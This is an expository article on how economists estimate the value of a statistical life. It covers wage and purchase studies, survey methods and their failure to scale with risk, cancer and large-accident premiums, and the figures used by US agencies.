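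A bigger worry is that many travelers misjudged the risks. Although 63 percent knew that the helicopter was the most dangerous option, 60 percent thought the ferry was the safest, when it was more dangerous than both the hovercraft and the water taxi. Only 7 percent correctly named the water taxi. Among those who chose the ferry, 84 percent gave safety as a reason. The model treats these people as accepting extra danger to save money, but many thought the ferry was both safe and cheap, so their VSL is probably higher than the estimate.

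Estimates from car purchases are less precise. Chris Rohlfs, Ryan Sullivan and Thomas Kniesner used changes in American air bag rules to estimate what buyers would pay for the protection. According to Lee and Taylor's summary, the median VSL was $10 million to $12 million in 2016 dollars, but the estimates ranged from below minus $10 million to above $18 million. A quarter of the values were negative, which, taken literally, means those buyers would have paid to avoid having an air bag.

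### Why the estimates range so widely

Viscusi's 1,025 estimates average $12.0 million, with an even larger standard deviation of $16.0 million. Part of this spread is error. Lee and Taylor's conventional regressions give widely different estimates for the same factories, depending on the industries compared and the measure of risk.

Some of the differences are real, because poorer people have less to spend on safety. León and Miguel cite a study in rural Kenya that used how much farther families walked for cleaner water to estimate that they would pay under $1,000 per child's death avoided. Income explains much less of the gap between American soldiers and factory workers. The soldiers earned about $30,000 a year and the factory workers about $38,000 in 2016 dollars, but the factory workers' VSL was roughly ten times as high. The soldiers' higher risk doesn't explain the gap, since their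 VSL rose with risk.

The most likely explanation is that the Army attracts people who are unusually willing to take risks. The large gap between combat and noncombat soldiers fits this explanation. Youth may also matter. The average soldier in the study was 24, and young men may believe they personally will survive. If so, the low figure is partly the result of soldiers underestimating their own risk, and knowing the Army's overall death rate would not correct that.

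In *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life* (2026), Payson, Dwyer and Payson complain that economists who produce these estimates have too little contact with those who use or criticize them, so basic assumptions go unexamined. They also argue that taking the median of widely different results creates a false impression of consensus. The choice of evidence can decide whether a safety rule is judged worthwhile. A rule that costs $3 million per death avoided would easily pass at the value from the factory inspections but fail at the average value from the Army.

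## Asking people what they would pay, and whether the answers scale with the risk

Economists cannot use wages to learn what safety is worth to retired people, or purchases to learn what cleaner air is worth to a household, because no household can buy it for itself alone. In such cases, economists describe a product or policy that would reduce people's risk and ask those people what they would pay for it. Economists call the answers stated preferences.

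Survey researchers can also vary the size of the risk reduction at random. When they do, they usually find that people would not pay about twice as much for twice the reduction, contrary to what the standard model predicts.

### From a shopping question to a VSL

Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo surveyed 1,000 French adults online in 2012. They invented a "Pesticide Safety System," which would produce food that looked and tasted the same as ordinary food but had safer residues. They asked each respondent to suppose that ordinary food carried a 3 or 4 in 10,000 annual risk of fatal illness, and that the safer food would lower it by 1 or 2 in 10,000. Colored areas on the screen showed the size of these risks.

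The researchers then named a price between €10 and €6,000 a year and asked which food the respondent would choose. They doubled the price for anyone who chose the safer food, halved it for anyone who refused it, and asked again. If someone accepts €200 but refuses €400 for a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000, dividing both prices by the reduction puts that person's VSL between €2 million and €4 million. A statistical model then combines the ranges for everyone in the sample.

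In contingent valuation, researchers ask people about paying for one described good. They can ask an open-ended question about the most a person would pay, but most shoppers are not used to answering that. A yes-or-no question about a given price is more familiar, but the price may influence the answer. In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly among options that differ in price, risk and sometimes other features, and researchers infer what they would pay for a lower risk.

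Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions*, used all three formats to ask 1,299 Polish adults about a drug against heart disease. In the open-ended question, people said they would pay an average of 378 zlotys a year to lower their risk of death by 1 in 1,000 over ten years. That is 3,780 zlotys over the decade, or about 3.8 million zlotys per statistical death. The choice experiment gave only about 1 million, but it measured something slightly different, the value of making a reduction larger rather than of getting one at all.

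The median open-ended answer was 150 zlotys, less than half the average, because a few people named very large sums. The gap was much larger in the French survey, where the conventional statistical model put the mean payment at about 450 times the median. Researchers often publish the median because very large answers hardly affect it. But cost-benefit analysis adds up what everybody would pay, and the median does not give that total.

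### What a flat answer does to the number

Suppose that people offer $50 for a safety product however much it reduces their risk.

| Reduction in the risk of death | Payment | VSL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $50 | $50 million |

A researcher can get almost any VSL by choosing which risk to ask about. A survey that asked only about the risk in the middle row would produce a plausible $5 million, and nobody would notice that a different risk would have given a different VSL.

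These answers lack what economists call scope sensitivity. Sensitivity is weak if people offer more for a larger risk reduction, and strong if the payment rises nearly in proportion to the reduction. Only the strong form makes the VSL roughly independent of the size of the reduction in the question.

Researchers can test for either form by asking the same person about two risk reductions, or by asking separate groups about one each. The first test is much easier to pass, because someone who has just offered $50 for one reduction can guess that a consistent person would offer more for a bigger one. People in separate groups have no earlier answer to guide them.

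### How far the answers fall short

In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed 25 surveys about risks of death. *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method* (Andersson and Svensson, 2007) reports that in most of these surveys people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk, but in none was the increase close to proportional. Later results are often no better. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo cite a 2007 survey on French air pollution by Brigitte Desaigues and colleagues, in which people would pay only 1.6 times as much to reduce a risk by 5 in 1,000 as by 1 in 1,000. The smaller reduction therefore implies a VSL about three times as high as the larger one does.

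In 2011, Henrik Lindhjem and colleagues collected about 850 survey estimates of the VSL from around the world. Later papers disagree about how many of these estimates passed a test of whether people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues write that fewer than 20 percent of 405 "studies" showed even weak sensitivity to the size of the reduction. The 405 are probably estimates, since one survey usually yields several. *Valuation of small and multiple health risks* (Andersson, Hole and Svensson, 2016) reports from the same review that 291 of 318 estimates (92 percent) passed when the same people valued both a smaller and a larger reduction, and 85 of 199 (43 percent) passed when separate groups valued each one. Those rates are hard to reconcile with a figure below 20 percent. The separate counts are more useful because they show how much the result depends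 on whether people see both reductions.

Andersson and colleagues ran their own experiment to show how misleading the easier test can be. They asked 1,250 Swedes to choose between policies against campylobacter, a bacterium in food and water that makes about 63,000 Swedes ill each year and kills fewer than five. One group saw policies that would prevent 1, 2 or 4 deaths a year, while the other saw policies that would prevent 100, 200 or 400. The choices were otherwise identical.

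Within each group, people preferred policies that prevented more deaths, so both groups passed the usual test. But the VSL was about $710 million in the group with the small numbers and $11 million in the group with the large ones. A benefit 100 times as large raised the implied payment by only about half. The groups did not seem to differ in other ways, since both valued preventing one case of illness at about $70,000.

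This experiment is an unusually hard test because the smallest reduction was about one death in a country of more than nine million people, far below the risks in most surveys. The researchers also could not tell the second group how many people currently die, because the true number is smaller than the number of deaths the policies would supposedly prevent. Still, the $11 million looks normal, and a researcher who had surveyed only that group would have had no reason to doubt it.

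Zawadzki and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall. Their respondents made twelve choices among drugs that would prevent 1, 2 or 4 deaths per 1,000 people over ten years, with the option of taking no drug. Going from 1 to 4 deaths prevented should be worth about three times as much as going from 1 to 2. Respondents valued it between 2.2 and 2.5 times as much, depending on the prices they saw, and the differences from three were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

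That comparison leaves out the step from no drug to the weakest drug, which would prevent 1 death. In the same statistical models, that step added more than twice as much utility as the step from 1 death prevented to 2. Some of the extra utility may be reasonable, because every drug would also keep people out of the hospital. But people may also have been paying for the idea of being protected, regardless of how much.

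### Dots, ladders and towns

One possible remedy is to explain the risks better. Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham tested this in 2001 with a survey about side-impact air bags. According to Sund's *Sensitivity to scope in contingent valuation* (2009), answers were close to proportional among people who saw an array of dots or a scale on which each step meant a tenfold change in risk, but not among those who saw an ordinary linear scale or no picture.

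Sund then tried the dots on a different problem, mailing questionnaires to 1,400 Swedes about a plan to put more defibrillators in public places. Some people read that the plan would raise survival after a cardiac arrest from 5 to 10 percent, and others that survival would rise from 5 to 15 percent, which would save twice as many people. Half saw an array of 10,000 dots, and the rest saw a table where they could look up the number of deaths in a town the size of their own.

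Neither the table nor the dots led people to offer more for the larger improvement. With the dots, they offered less for it than for the smaller one, both when they answered yes or no to a price and when they named their own sum. The implied VSL fell from 44 million Swedish kronor for the smaller improvement to 13 million for the larger one.

Sund's test of the larger improvement was small, with about 200 questionnaires for each aid and a response rate of 43 percent. Everyone in town shares the defibrillators, so some people may leave it to their neighbors to pay, whereas the buyer of an air bag keeps the whole benefit. People may also have doubted that survival could triple. These differences might explain why the dots worked less well than in the air bag survey, but they also mean that a visual aid that works for one product may fail for another. Zawadzki and colleagues showed people a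 grid of 1,000 squares and quizzed them about it. Telling half of them the correct answers made no clear difference to what they would pay.

### Why the answers do not scale

Some people misunderstand the question or barely read it. In a practice question, Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo asked respondents to choose between two kinds of apples, one both safer and cheaper than the other. About one in five chose the riskier, more expensive kind.

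Andersson and Svensson tested whether people who reason better give answers that scale more closely with the risk. They gave 200 Swedish students five minutes to answer 17 questions on logic, arithmetic and probability. The students then said what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying on a bus by 4 in 100,000 and by 6 in 100,000. Among students with high scores, 77 percent offered more for the larger reduction, compared with 59 percent of those with low scores. Skill with probabilities predicted how close a student's answers came to being proportional to the risk reduction, but skill at pure computation did not. This suggests that the high scorers' answers weren't better just because they tried harder.

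Even so, 36.5 percent of the students did not offer more for the larger reduction, although they answered both questions in one sitting. The average ratio between the two payments was 1.58, close to the correct 1.5, but only 14 percent of students gave a ratio of exactly 1.5. Ratios that were far too high had offset ratios that were far too low. A survey can therefore pass a test based on averages even when few respondents answer consistently.

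Trouble with small probabilities cannot explain all of the inconsistency, because people are also inconsistent when the question involves no probabilities. In an American experiment published in 2023, 600 people weighed the costs of a national regulation against the lives it would prolong. When researchers supplied the number of lives (10, 100 or 1,000), people generally raised the cost they would accept by less than tenfold for each tenfold increase in lives, so the value per life fell. For example, somebody who accepts only five times the cost for ten times the lives has halved the value of each life. When researchers supplied the cost ($100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion), people generally raised the number of lives they required by less than tenfold for each tenfold increase in cost, so the value per life rose. Both patterns are difficult to reconcile with a stable value per life.

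People may also ignore risk reductions below some threshold, but that would explain why their answers don't rise with the size of the reduction only if they treat every reduction above the threshold as equally good. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues add that people may think only about a single year. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year sounds negligible, but over forty years it comes to about 1 in 250.

People may also replace the researcher's numbers with their own. Leiter and Pruckner (2007), in *Proportionality of willingness to pay to small changes in risk*, interviewed 1,005 residents of Tyrol, in the Austrian Alps, and asked what monthly insurance premium they would pay to maintain protective avalanche barriers. Without the barriers, the annual risk of dying in an avalanche would rise from 1 in 42,500 to either 2 or 4 in 42,500. The second increase is three times as large as the first, but the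 average premium people said they would pay was only 1.4 times as high.

Leiter and Pruckner suspected that many people did not believe in a fourfold risk, which would have meant about 64 deaths a year in Tyrol, when 45 people had died in the worst recent winter. After they adjusted for experience of avalanches, beliefs about personal risk and similar attitudes, the ratio rose to 2.9, close to the 3 that theory predicts.

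However, the adjusted ratio applies to a man who has no experience of avalanches, does not think his own risk is below average, and places the general risk at the very bottom of the scale. Such a man is unusual, since about 70 percent of those interviewed thought their own risk was below average. For a man who thought so and had a typical view of the general risk, the same equation again gives a ratio of about 1.4. People may well have been valuing a smaller change than the one in the question, but an analyst who doesn't know the size of that change doesn't know what to divide their payments by.

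Budgets do not explain much either, since paying for a small risk reduction barely reduces a person's wealth. But people may set themselves a much tighter limit than their income. Sund reports that Jane Beattie and colleagues concluded in 1998 that some British respondents had a mental account of £50 to £200 a year for "good things." If people give a safety program whatever is in that account, their payment will not depend on how many lives the program saves.

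The most damaging explanation is that many people have no settled preference to report. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that answers to such surveys reflect what people would pay for moral satisfaction. In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to cover oil ponds and save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

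Richard Carson and other defenders of surveys blame poor design. They point out that the bird researchers recruited people in a shopping mall and described the three numbers as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the bird population, which hardly sound different. Carson counted 31 surveys from 1984 to 1997 that passed a test between groups and 4 that failed. But most of those surveys did not concern small risks of death, which Carson and his colleagues regard as the hardest case.

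People without a settled preference can still give orderly answers. The first amount they name may be almost arbitrary, but they can then adjust later answers in a sensible direction. This would explain why the Swedish groups in the campylobacter experiment each preferred to save more lives but put such different values on a life. Misunderstanding and disbelief surely also contribute to scope insensitivity, but they do not explain the gap between the two tests as easily.

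### Correcting the answers

Researchers usually calculate the VSL by dividing a payment by its risk reduction. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo propose a "scope-revealing VSL," which divides the difference between two payments by the difference between the two risk reductions. Suppose people would pay $100 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000 and $135 for a reduction of 2 in 10,000. The usual method gives a VSL of $1 million from the first answer and $675,000 from the second. The scope-revealing VSL is the extra $35 divided by the extra 1 in 10,000, or $350,000. All three figures would be the same if the payments were proportional to the risk reductions.

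In the French survey, doubling the risk reduction raised payments by a factor of 1.35. The median VSL for a respondent's own risk was €4.9 million by the usual method and €2.2 million by the scope-revealing method. If payments don't change with the size of the risk reduction, the scope-revealing VSL is zero, and for Sund's dots it would be negative. Zero makes sense if people were paying for moral satisfaction, because the calculation removes any part of the payment that doesn't depend on the risk. But if people care about surviving and cannot tell two small numbers apart, zero is as wrong as the usual method's figure.

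Herrera-Araujo and colleagues would instead ask about risks of several percent, such as the chance of getting cancer over a lifetime. People understand and remember a risk of 1 in 100 better than one of 1 in 1,000. Payments for such large reductions differ from the VSL even in theory, so the researchers designed a correction for the effects of income and baseline risk. They tested it on simulated answers and recovered the values they had put in.

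The test shows that the mathematics works for simulated respondents who obey the standard model, but real people may not obey it. Sund's respondents also saw simple percentages, and they did not offer more for the larger improvement. If people offer the same sum to remove a 1 percent risk as to remove a 2 percent risk, correcting for income will not fix their answers.

In 1999, Carthy and colleagues in Britain broke the task into smaller steps, an approach known as the chained method. People say what they would pay to avoid a nonfatal injury and what risk of death they would accept in a treatment that would otherwise cure it. If a person would pay $2,000 to avoid the injury and considers it as bad as a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the implied VSL is $2 million.

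With the chained method, people don't have to put a price directly on a tiny risk of death. But the multiplication in the last step assumes, without testing it, that the amount people would pay is proportional to the risk, and any error in either answer carries through to the VSL. If the same person had said 1 in 500, which may not feel very different, the VSL would be $1 million.

### Keeping only the answers that pass

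Researchers can also separate the consistent answers from the rest. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo did this with latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers. The researcher does not define the groups in advance, and the method estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group. The French answers fell into three groups.

| Pattern of answers | Share | Increase in payment when the reduction doubles | Predicted payment per year | Mean VSL |
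|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly responds to the size of the reduction | 29% | 1.1 times | €1,096 (median) | €17.4 million |
| Passes the four main tests | 42% | 1.7 times | €31 (median) | €2.4 million |
| Exceeds what people could afford | 29% | 2.9 times | over €200,000 | too large to report |

When Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo used only the first question about an individual and the question about the household, the pooled answers passed the tests for scope, baseline risk and income. That meant little, because only one group passed when the groups were tested separately. They suggest using that group's value of roughly €2 million, and found that the group was similar to the whole sample in age, sex, education and income.

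The group passed partly because the estimates are imprecise. Payments rose by a factor of 1.7 when the risk reduction doubled, but the margin of error runs from about 1.1 to 2.5. The estimated effect of baseline risk, which should be almost zero, was large, and the group passed that test only because the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The group failed an additional test because it would pay no more to protect a whole household than to protect one person. When Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo repeated the analysis with only the first yes-or-no answer to each question, they found two groups, and neither passed every test.

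The people in the passing group were not the ones who understood the survey best, either. Those who chose the right apples in the practice question were 13 percentage points more likely to be in the group that hardly responded to the size of the reduction, and no more likely to be in the passing group. People who seldom bought organic food were 18 points more likely to be in the passing group, while people who worried about pesticides were 12 points less likely. Keeping only the passing group therefore gives less weight to people who cared most about this danger, some of whom may really have been willing to pay more.

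Andersson and Svensson similarly object to excluding people who fail a test of probability, because the remaining answers may not represent the population. In their own sample, students with higher scores did not offer significantly more or less money, so excluding the others might not have changed the average much. It might not have improved the answers either, since scope sensitivity did not improve when Hammitt and Graham kept only the people in their 1999 survey who had answered a probability question correctly. People who were more confident in their answers did offer amounts closer to proportional to the reduction in risk.

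Discarding inconsistent answers is still better than averaging them in, because a person who offers the same sum for any reduction has not shown how they trade money against risk. But consistent answers can be arbitrary too. Someone who offers €10 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000 and €20 for 2 in 10,000 passes the proportionality test, and so does someone who offers €1,000 and €2,000. Their VSLs are €100,000 and €10 million, and passing the test is no evidence that either would really pay.

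## Carrying the value over to cancer and public hazards

Governments rarely have a reliable estimate for the risk that a policy would reduce, so they borrow a value from another risk, which economists call benefit transfer. EPA's default VSL comes from 26 studies, 21 of which used wages. The agency applies it to people who breathe polluted air or drink contaminated water. But environmental rules generally do not prevent the workplace and car accidents behind many of the estimates, as the agency acknowledged in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy* (2010). Any error in the transfer has a large effect, because avoided deaths account for most of the monetized benefits of many such rules.

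### How the deaths differ

A worker who falls from a roof often dies at once, while someone with cancer may be ill for years before dying. We can compare the two deaths by setting the utility of dying suddenly at 0 and the utility of staying healthy at 1. Someone who would rather die suddenly than die of cancer on the same date gives the cancer death a negative utility, such as −0.5. For this person, avoiding the cancer death is a gain of 1.5, compared with 1 for avoiding the sudden death, so their VSL is 1.5 times as high for cancer as for sudden death.

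The dates matter, however, because in a comparison between a fatal crash today and a fatal cancer that begins today, the cancer leaves some extra time to live. That time may have a utility above 0, which would make the VSL lower for the cancer than for the crash. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy* (2011), by a panel of outside experts, therefore recommends that analysts keep the two comparisons separate.

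Exposure to a carcinogen this year may cause a death decades from now. The delay between exposure and the first symptoms is the latency period. EPA applies the full VSL at the expected date of death and then discounts it to the present. If the VSL is $10 million, preventing a death 20 years from now is worth $5.5 million today at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and $2.6 million at 7 percent. However, EPA cites two surveys in which respondents' discount rates over latency periods were close to zero.

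Consent matters when applying a VSL based on wages to the general public, because people who accept dangerous jobs tend to mind danger less than others do. Pollution reaches people whether they mind it or not, so on this count the wage-based VSL is probably too low for the public. The effect of lacking control is harder to determine. The standard model includes only the chance of dying and the utility of each outcome, so it doesn't imply that people would pay more to remove a risk just because somebody else created it. They may still want to pay more, but how much can only be found by measuring it.

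Workers are also younger and healthier than many of the people whom pollution kills. Theory does not settle whether the VSL falls with age. Poor health can lower the VSL by making survival less enjoyable, but can also raise it by making spending less enjoyable.

Finally, cleaner air also protects other people, while a worker's extra pay compensates only for that worker's own risk. Many people would pay something for their neighbors' safety, but analysts cannot always count that amount as a benefit. Suppose a woman values cleaner air at $100 and pays $100 in extra taxes for it. She is no better off, so a neighbor who respects her priorities has no reason to pay toward it on her behalf. A neighbor who cares about her safety but not her taxes would still pay, and economists generally count that payment. The EPA Science Advisory Board concluded that researchers could not yet measure these two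 motives separately. It also found little evidence that concern for others has much effect on what people would pay.

### Cancer and road deaths

The cancer premium is any extra amount people would pay to avoid a given chance of dying from cancer, compared with the same chance of dying from another cause. A few economists have looked for it in house prices. In 2000, Ted Gayer and colleagues estimated from prices around American hazardous waste sites that buyers would pay about $5.5 million per cancer case avoided, in 2009 dollars. Lucas Davis estimated $3.7 million to $11.1 million per case from house prices after a cluster of childhood leukemia in Nevada. These figures are similar to ordinary VSLs, but they may still include a premium, because not every case is fatal and the deaths come later. If buyers expected half of the patients to survive, $5.5 million per case could mean as much as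 $11 million per death.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys. In a risk-risk trade-off, people choose between two dangers, with no money involved. Someone who is indifferent between an extra 50 in 60 million chance of dying of cancer and an extra 100 in 60 million chance of dying on the road has a VSL for cancer twice as high as for road deaths.

Van Houtven and colleagues used this method in a national American survey, *Cancer premiums and latency effects* (2008). They described fatal stomach, liver and brain cancers with two or five years of illness. People gave a cancer death three times the weight of an immediate road death when the latency was five years, and 1.5 times the weight when it was 25 years.

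In 2014, Viscusi, Joel Huber and Jason Bell asked Americans what they would pay to avoid bladder cancer with a ten-year latency. After allowing for discounting, they reported a premium of 21 percent over the VSLs that other studies had found for sudden deaths. VSLs vary so much from study to study that a gap of this size could easily have a cause other than cancer. The EPA Science Advisory Board had advised against such outside comparisons for this reason.

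McDonald, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*, tried to separate the effects of illness and delay. They interviewed 157 people aged 30 to 50 in Newcastle, England, using risk-risk trade-offs with the same baseline risk for both kinds of death. The cancer involved a year of illness unless the question said otherwise. The ratios below are geometric means, calculated after the researchers removed extreme answers.

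| First death | Second death | Weight of the first relative to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, year after next | Road, year after next | 9.3 |
| Cancer, in 10 years | Road, in 10 years | 9.8 |
| Cancer, in 10 years | Road, year after next | 0.8 |
| Cancer, in 25 years | Road, year after next | 0.3 |
| Cancer, year after next | Cancer, in 10 years | 22 |
| Cancer, year after next | Cancer, in 25 years | 26 |
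| Cancer after two weeks' illness, in 10 years | Road after two weeks' illness, in 10 years | 0.9 |

People considered a cancer death much worse than a road death on the same date, but a delay of about ten years removed this premium. The premium also disappeared when both deaths followed two weeks of illness, so the word "cancer" seems to have had no effect of its own.

The size of the same-date premium is much less certain. McDonald and colleagues prefer 1.43, derived indirectly. Between the 10-year cancer and the 25-year cancer, the weight relative to a road death falls by 7.4 percent a year, and adding back eight years of discounting at that rate raises 0.8 to 1.43. But people who compared same-date deaths directly gave cancer 9.3 times the weight of a road death. The indirect method assumes a constant discount rate, and people's answers don't fit a constant rate. Delaying a cancer death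 from the year after next to ten years from now made it 22 times less bad, while a further 15 years made almost no difference. The sample was also small, and the margin of error for the 9.3 ratio runs from about 5 to 18.

### Cancer and other diseases

Researchers who compare deaths from cancer with other slow deaths have mostly found no premium for cancer. In a survey published in 2010, Hammitt and Kevin Haninger asked Americans about pesticides that might cause a fatal disease of the brain, bladder, liver or white blood cells. They varied at random whether the disease was a cancer and whether it would begin in 1, 10 or 20 years. People would not pay significantly more to avoid the cancers than to avoid the other diseases. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo based their French survey on the same questionnaire and found no premium either.

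In *Demand for Health Risk Reductions*, Cameron and DeShazo (2013) asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between costly programs against various fatal illnesses and no program. In an earlier analysis, they found that people would pay more to avoid breast and prostate cancer than colon, lung or skin cancer. They found no premium for cancer over heart attacks and other diseases. In a Canadian survey about tap water, Wiktor Adamowicz and colleagues found that people valued avoiding a cancer death about 15 percent less than avoiding a death from microbes.

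A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the values are equal. Hammitt and Jin-Tan Liu found in 2004 that people in Taiwan would pay about a third more to avoid lung or liver cancer than to avoid other chronic diseases. That difference could have arisen by chance, but it is also compatible with a sizable premium. The French result is also weaker than it looks, because 58 percent of the answers came from groups that failed the researchers' validity tests.

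Part of the disagreement comes from what cancer is compared with. If people dislike cancer mainly because of the illness before death, they will pay more to avoid it than to avoid a crash, but no more than to avoid another disease that is just as long and painful. Answers to the question about two weeks of illness support this explanation.

Illness and latency also explain some of the differences among the comparisons with road deaths. McDonald and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the answers they collected. In that model, a death from cancer with five years' latency and two years' illness has 3.2 times the weight of an immediate road death, close to the American result of three. For a death 20 to 25 years away, the model gives ratios of 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 1.5 in the American survey.

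Some of the conflict remains. Hammitt and Haninger's values for cancer were not significantly different from those for road accidents either, but Anna Alberini and Milan Ščasný found that Italians gave cancer deaths almost twice the weight of road deaths and Czechs about 2.5 times, with latencies of ten years or less. Their study did not specify the type of cancer, so people may have imagined very different illnesses.

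### The premium in official guidance

In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, used a value of about £1 million for most deaths and twice that for cancer deaths. The doubling had some support from a 1985 British survey in which people would pay almost twice as much to reduce cancer deaths as to reduce the same number of road deaths. HSE later paid for the Newcastle interviews, and McDonald and colleagues found no evidence for a doubling once they allowed for latency. HSE still recommended the doubling when they published in 2016. The European Commission recommended a premium of 50 percent.

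In 2000, the US EPA's Science Advisory Board advised against any premium for cancer and accepted adjustments only for the timing of the risk. In 2010, EPA proposed a placeholder premium of 50 percent, close to the 52 percent average of nine studies.

The Board replied in 2011 that the agency should refine the figure before using it. The nine studies covered different cancers and compared them with different causes of death, and six of the nine premiums were between −15 and +30 percent. EPA had also recorded Van Houtven and colleagues' result as a premium of 300 percent, but they found a value three times as high, which is a premium of 200 percent. Correcting this mistake lowers the average to 41 percent, and leaving that study out lowers it to 21 percent.

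In *Valuing mortality risk reductions for policy* (2016), EPA replaced the separate premium with a plan to pool cancer studies with other studies. Only two of the American surveys that met its standards directly compared cancer deaths with other deaths, and neither found a premium. In January 2026, EPA was still telling its analysts to use one central value in all analyses while it worked on new guidance.

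For cancers with a long latency, the discount rate can matter more than the premium. If a rule would prevent ten cancer deaths 20 years from now and the VSL is $10 million, the present value of the benefit at a discount rate of 3 percent is $55 million without a premium and $83 million with a premium of 50 percent. At 7 percent, it is only $39 million even with the premium.

### Accidents that kill many people

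In 1994, British Rail adopted two values per death. It used the government's road value of £715,330 for accidents in which people had substantial control, such as single deaths on platforms. It used £2 million for risks that people could not control and that threatened many of them at once. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, explain that the higher figure came from the judgment of experienced decision makers, not from a survey of passengers.

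London Underground asked the public how much they valued preventing deaths on the Underground compared with deaths on the roads (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995, *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*). A fire at King's Cross station had killed 31 people in 1987, and analysts expected about half of future Underground deaths to occur in accidents that killed ten or more. The risk to each passenger was too small for useful questions about money, so the researchers asked people to compare safety programs. Someone who considers preventing 20 deaths on the Underground as good as preventing 30 on the roads values preventing an Underground death 1.5 times as highly as preventing a road death.

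About 220 people took part, in 30 focus groups. Two thirds rejected the statement that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. Asked to choose between preventing 25 to 30 deaths in large accidents and preventing the same number in small ones, 23 percent chose the large accidents, 46 percent the small ones, and the rest had no preference. On average, people valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as highly as preventing one in a small accident. But some participants doubted that spending could prevent large accidents, which tend to have unique and unpredictable causes, so their answers may partly reflect that doubt.

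People seemed to value safety on the Underground more highly than safety on the roads, by an average ratio of 1.51. Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed this premium entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility. Most of the premium later disappeared when researchers averaged the answers differently.

The original method averages each person's ratio of the two values, which can show a preference that the group doesn't have. If half the people in a group value safety on the Underground twice as highly as on the roads, and the other half do the reverse, the group as a whole favors neither, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25 in favor of the Underground. If the researcher divides the road value by the Underground value instead, the average is again 1.25, but in favor of the roads. The newer method gives each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction, such as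 0.5 if the person values it half as much. The researcher then divides one option's average score by the other's, which gives a ratio of 1 for this group.

With the newer method, the premium for the Underground over the roads falls from 51 to 16 percent, and Jones-Lee and Spackman describe the two values as effectively equal. The ratio for large accidents falls from 0.98 to 0.79. The method prevents a few wild answers from dominating the result, but it also gives less weight to strong preferences. Someone who values one option 100 times as highly as the other affects the average only slightly more than someone who values it 10 times as highly. Cost-benefit analysis normally counts strong preferences in full.

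Later surveys also found little or no premium. For *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety*, Chilton, Covey and colleagues asked 130 people in 1998 to compare road deaths with deaths on the railways, in house fires and in fires in public places. People gave all three less weight than road deaths, and the ratio of the weight on a rail death to that on a road death was 0.83. After a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, the researchers questioned another 150. The rail ratio rose to 1.00 overall, and to 1.16 among people who traveled at least 1,000 miles a year by train.

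The researchers suggest that people dread rail accidents more but also consider them less likely, and that the two effects cancel out. In the standard model, though, a lower baseline risk should barely change the value of preventing a death. People may instead have thought the railways were already safe enough, which would resemble the thresholds some people apply to small risks.

In 2006, researchers questioned nearly 3,000 people about different kinds of rail death. Respondents gave a death in a large collision 1.18 times the weight of a responsible passenger's death in a single-victim accident, and a death in a large tunnel fire 1.11 times. The victim's behavior made a much bigger difference. The weight was 0.41 for an adult trespasser taking a shortcut and 0.33 for a drunk passenger who fell from the platform. The researchers recommended a lower value for people who behaved irresponsibly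 or illegally. The rail industry, which in 2003 had adopted the road value for all accidents, doubted that it could defend such a discount in court and kept a single value.

All these surveys asked people how to divide a safety budget, mostly for the benefit of strangers. The VSL measures what people would pay to reduce their own risk, and someone might ignore the size of an accident when protecting others but still pay more to avoid being in a large one. The large accidents in the Underground questions killed about 30 people, so the answers are weak evidence about disasters that would kill thousands or millions.

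## How governments set and use the number

The US Department of Health and Human Services values each death that its rules would prevent in 2026 at $14.1 million. According to Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, the department based this figure on a review it commissioned, which kept only studies that met set criteria. The resulting values for the average American ran from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, and the department took the midpoint, $9.0 million, as its central value. Because a midpoint depends only on the two ends of the range, a top value of $16 million would have raised the central value by about $1 million.

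The department then raised these values by about 55 percent to account for inflation and real earnings growth up to 2025. For later years it adds 1.117 percent a year, the rate at which the Congressional Budget Office expects real earnings to grow. This assumes that the VSL rises as fast as income, whereas the standard model implies only that it rises with income. The range for 2026 is $6.6 million to $21.5 million, and the central value reaches $15.6 million by 2035.

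The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The two departments' close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both started from about $9 million in 2012 or 2013 and have since adjusted for prices and incomes. Neither figure reflects much new research on what people will pay for safety.

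EPA's default of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars is roughly $11.7 million today, according to a January 2026 report in The Daily Beast. In 1983, the agency suggested a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars. From 2004, its air office used the equivalent of $6.6 million in 2006 dollars, based on three newer reviews of the research. EPA later went back to the older, higher value because it had never put the newer one through scientific peer review.

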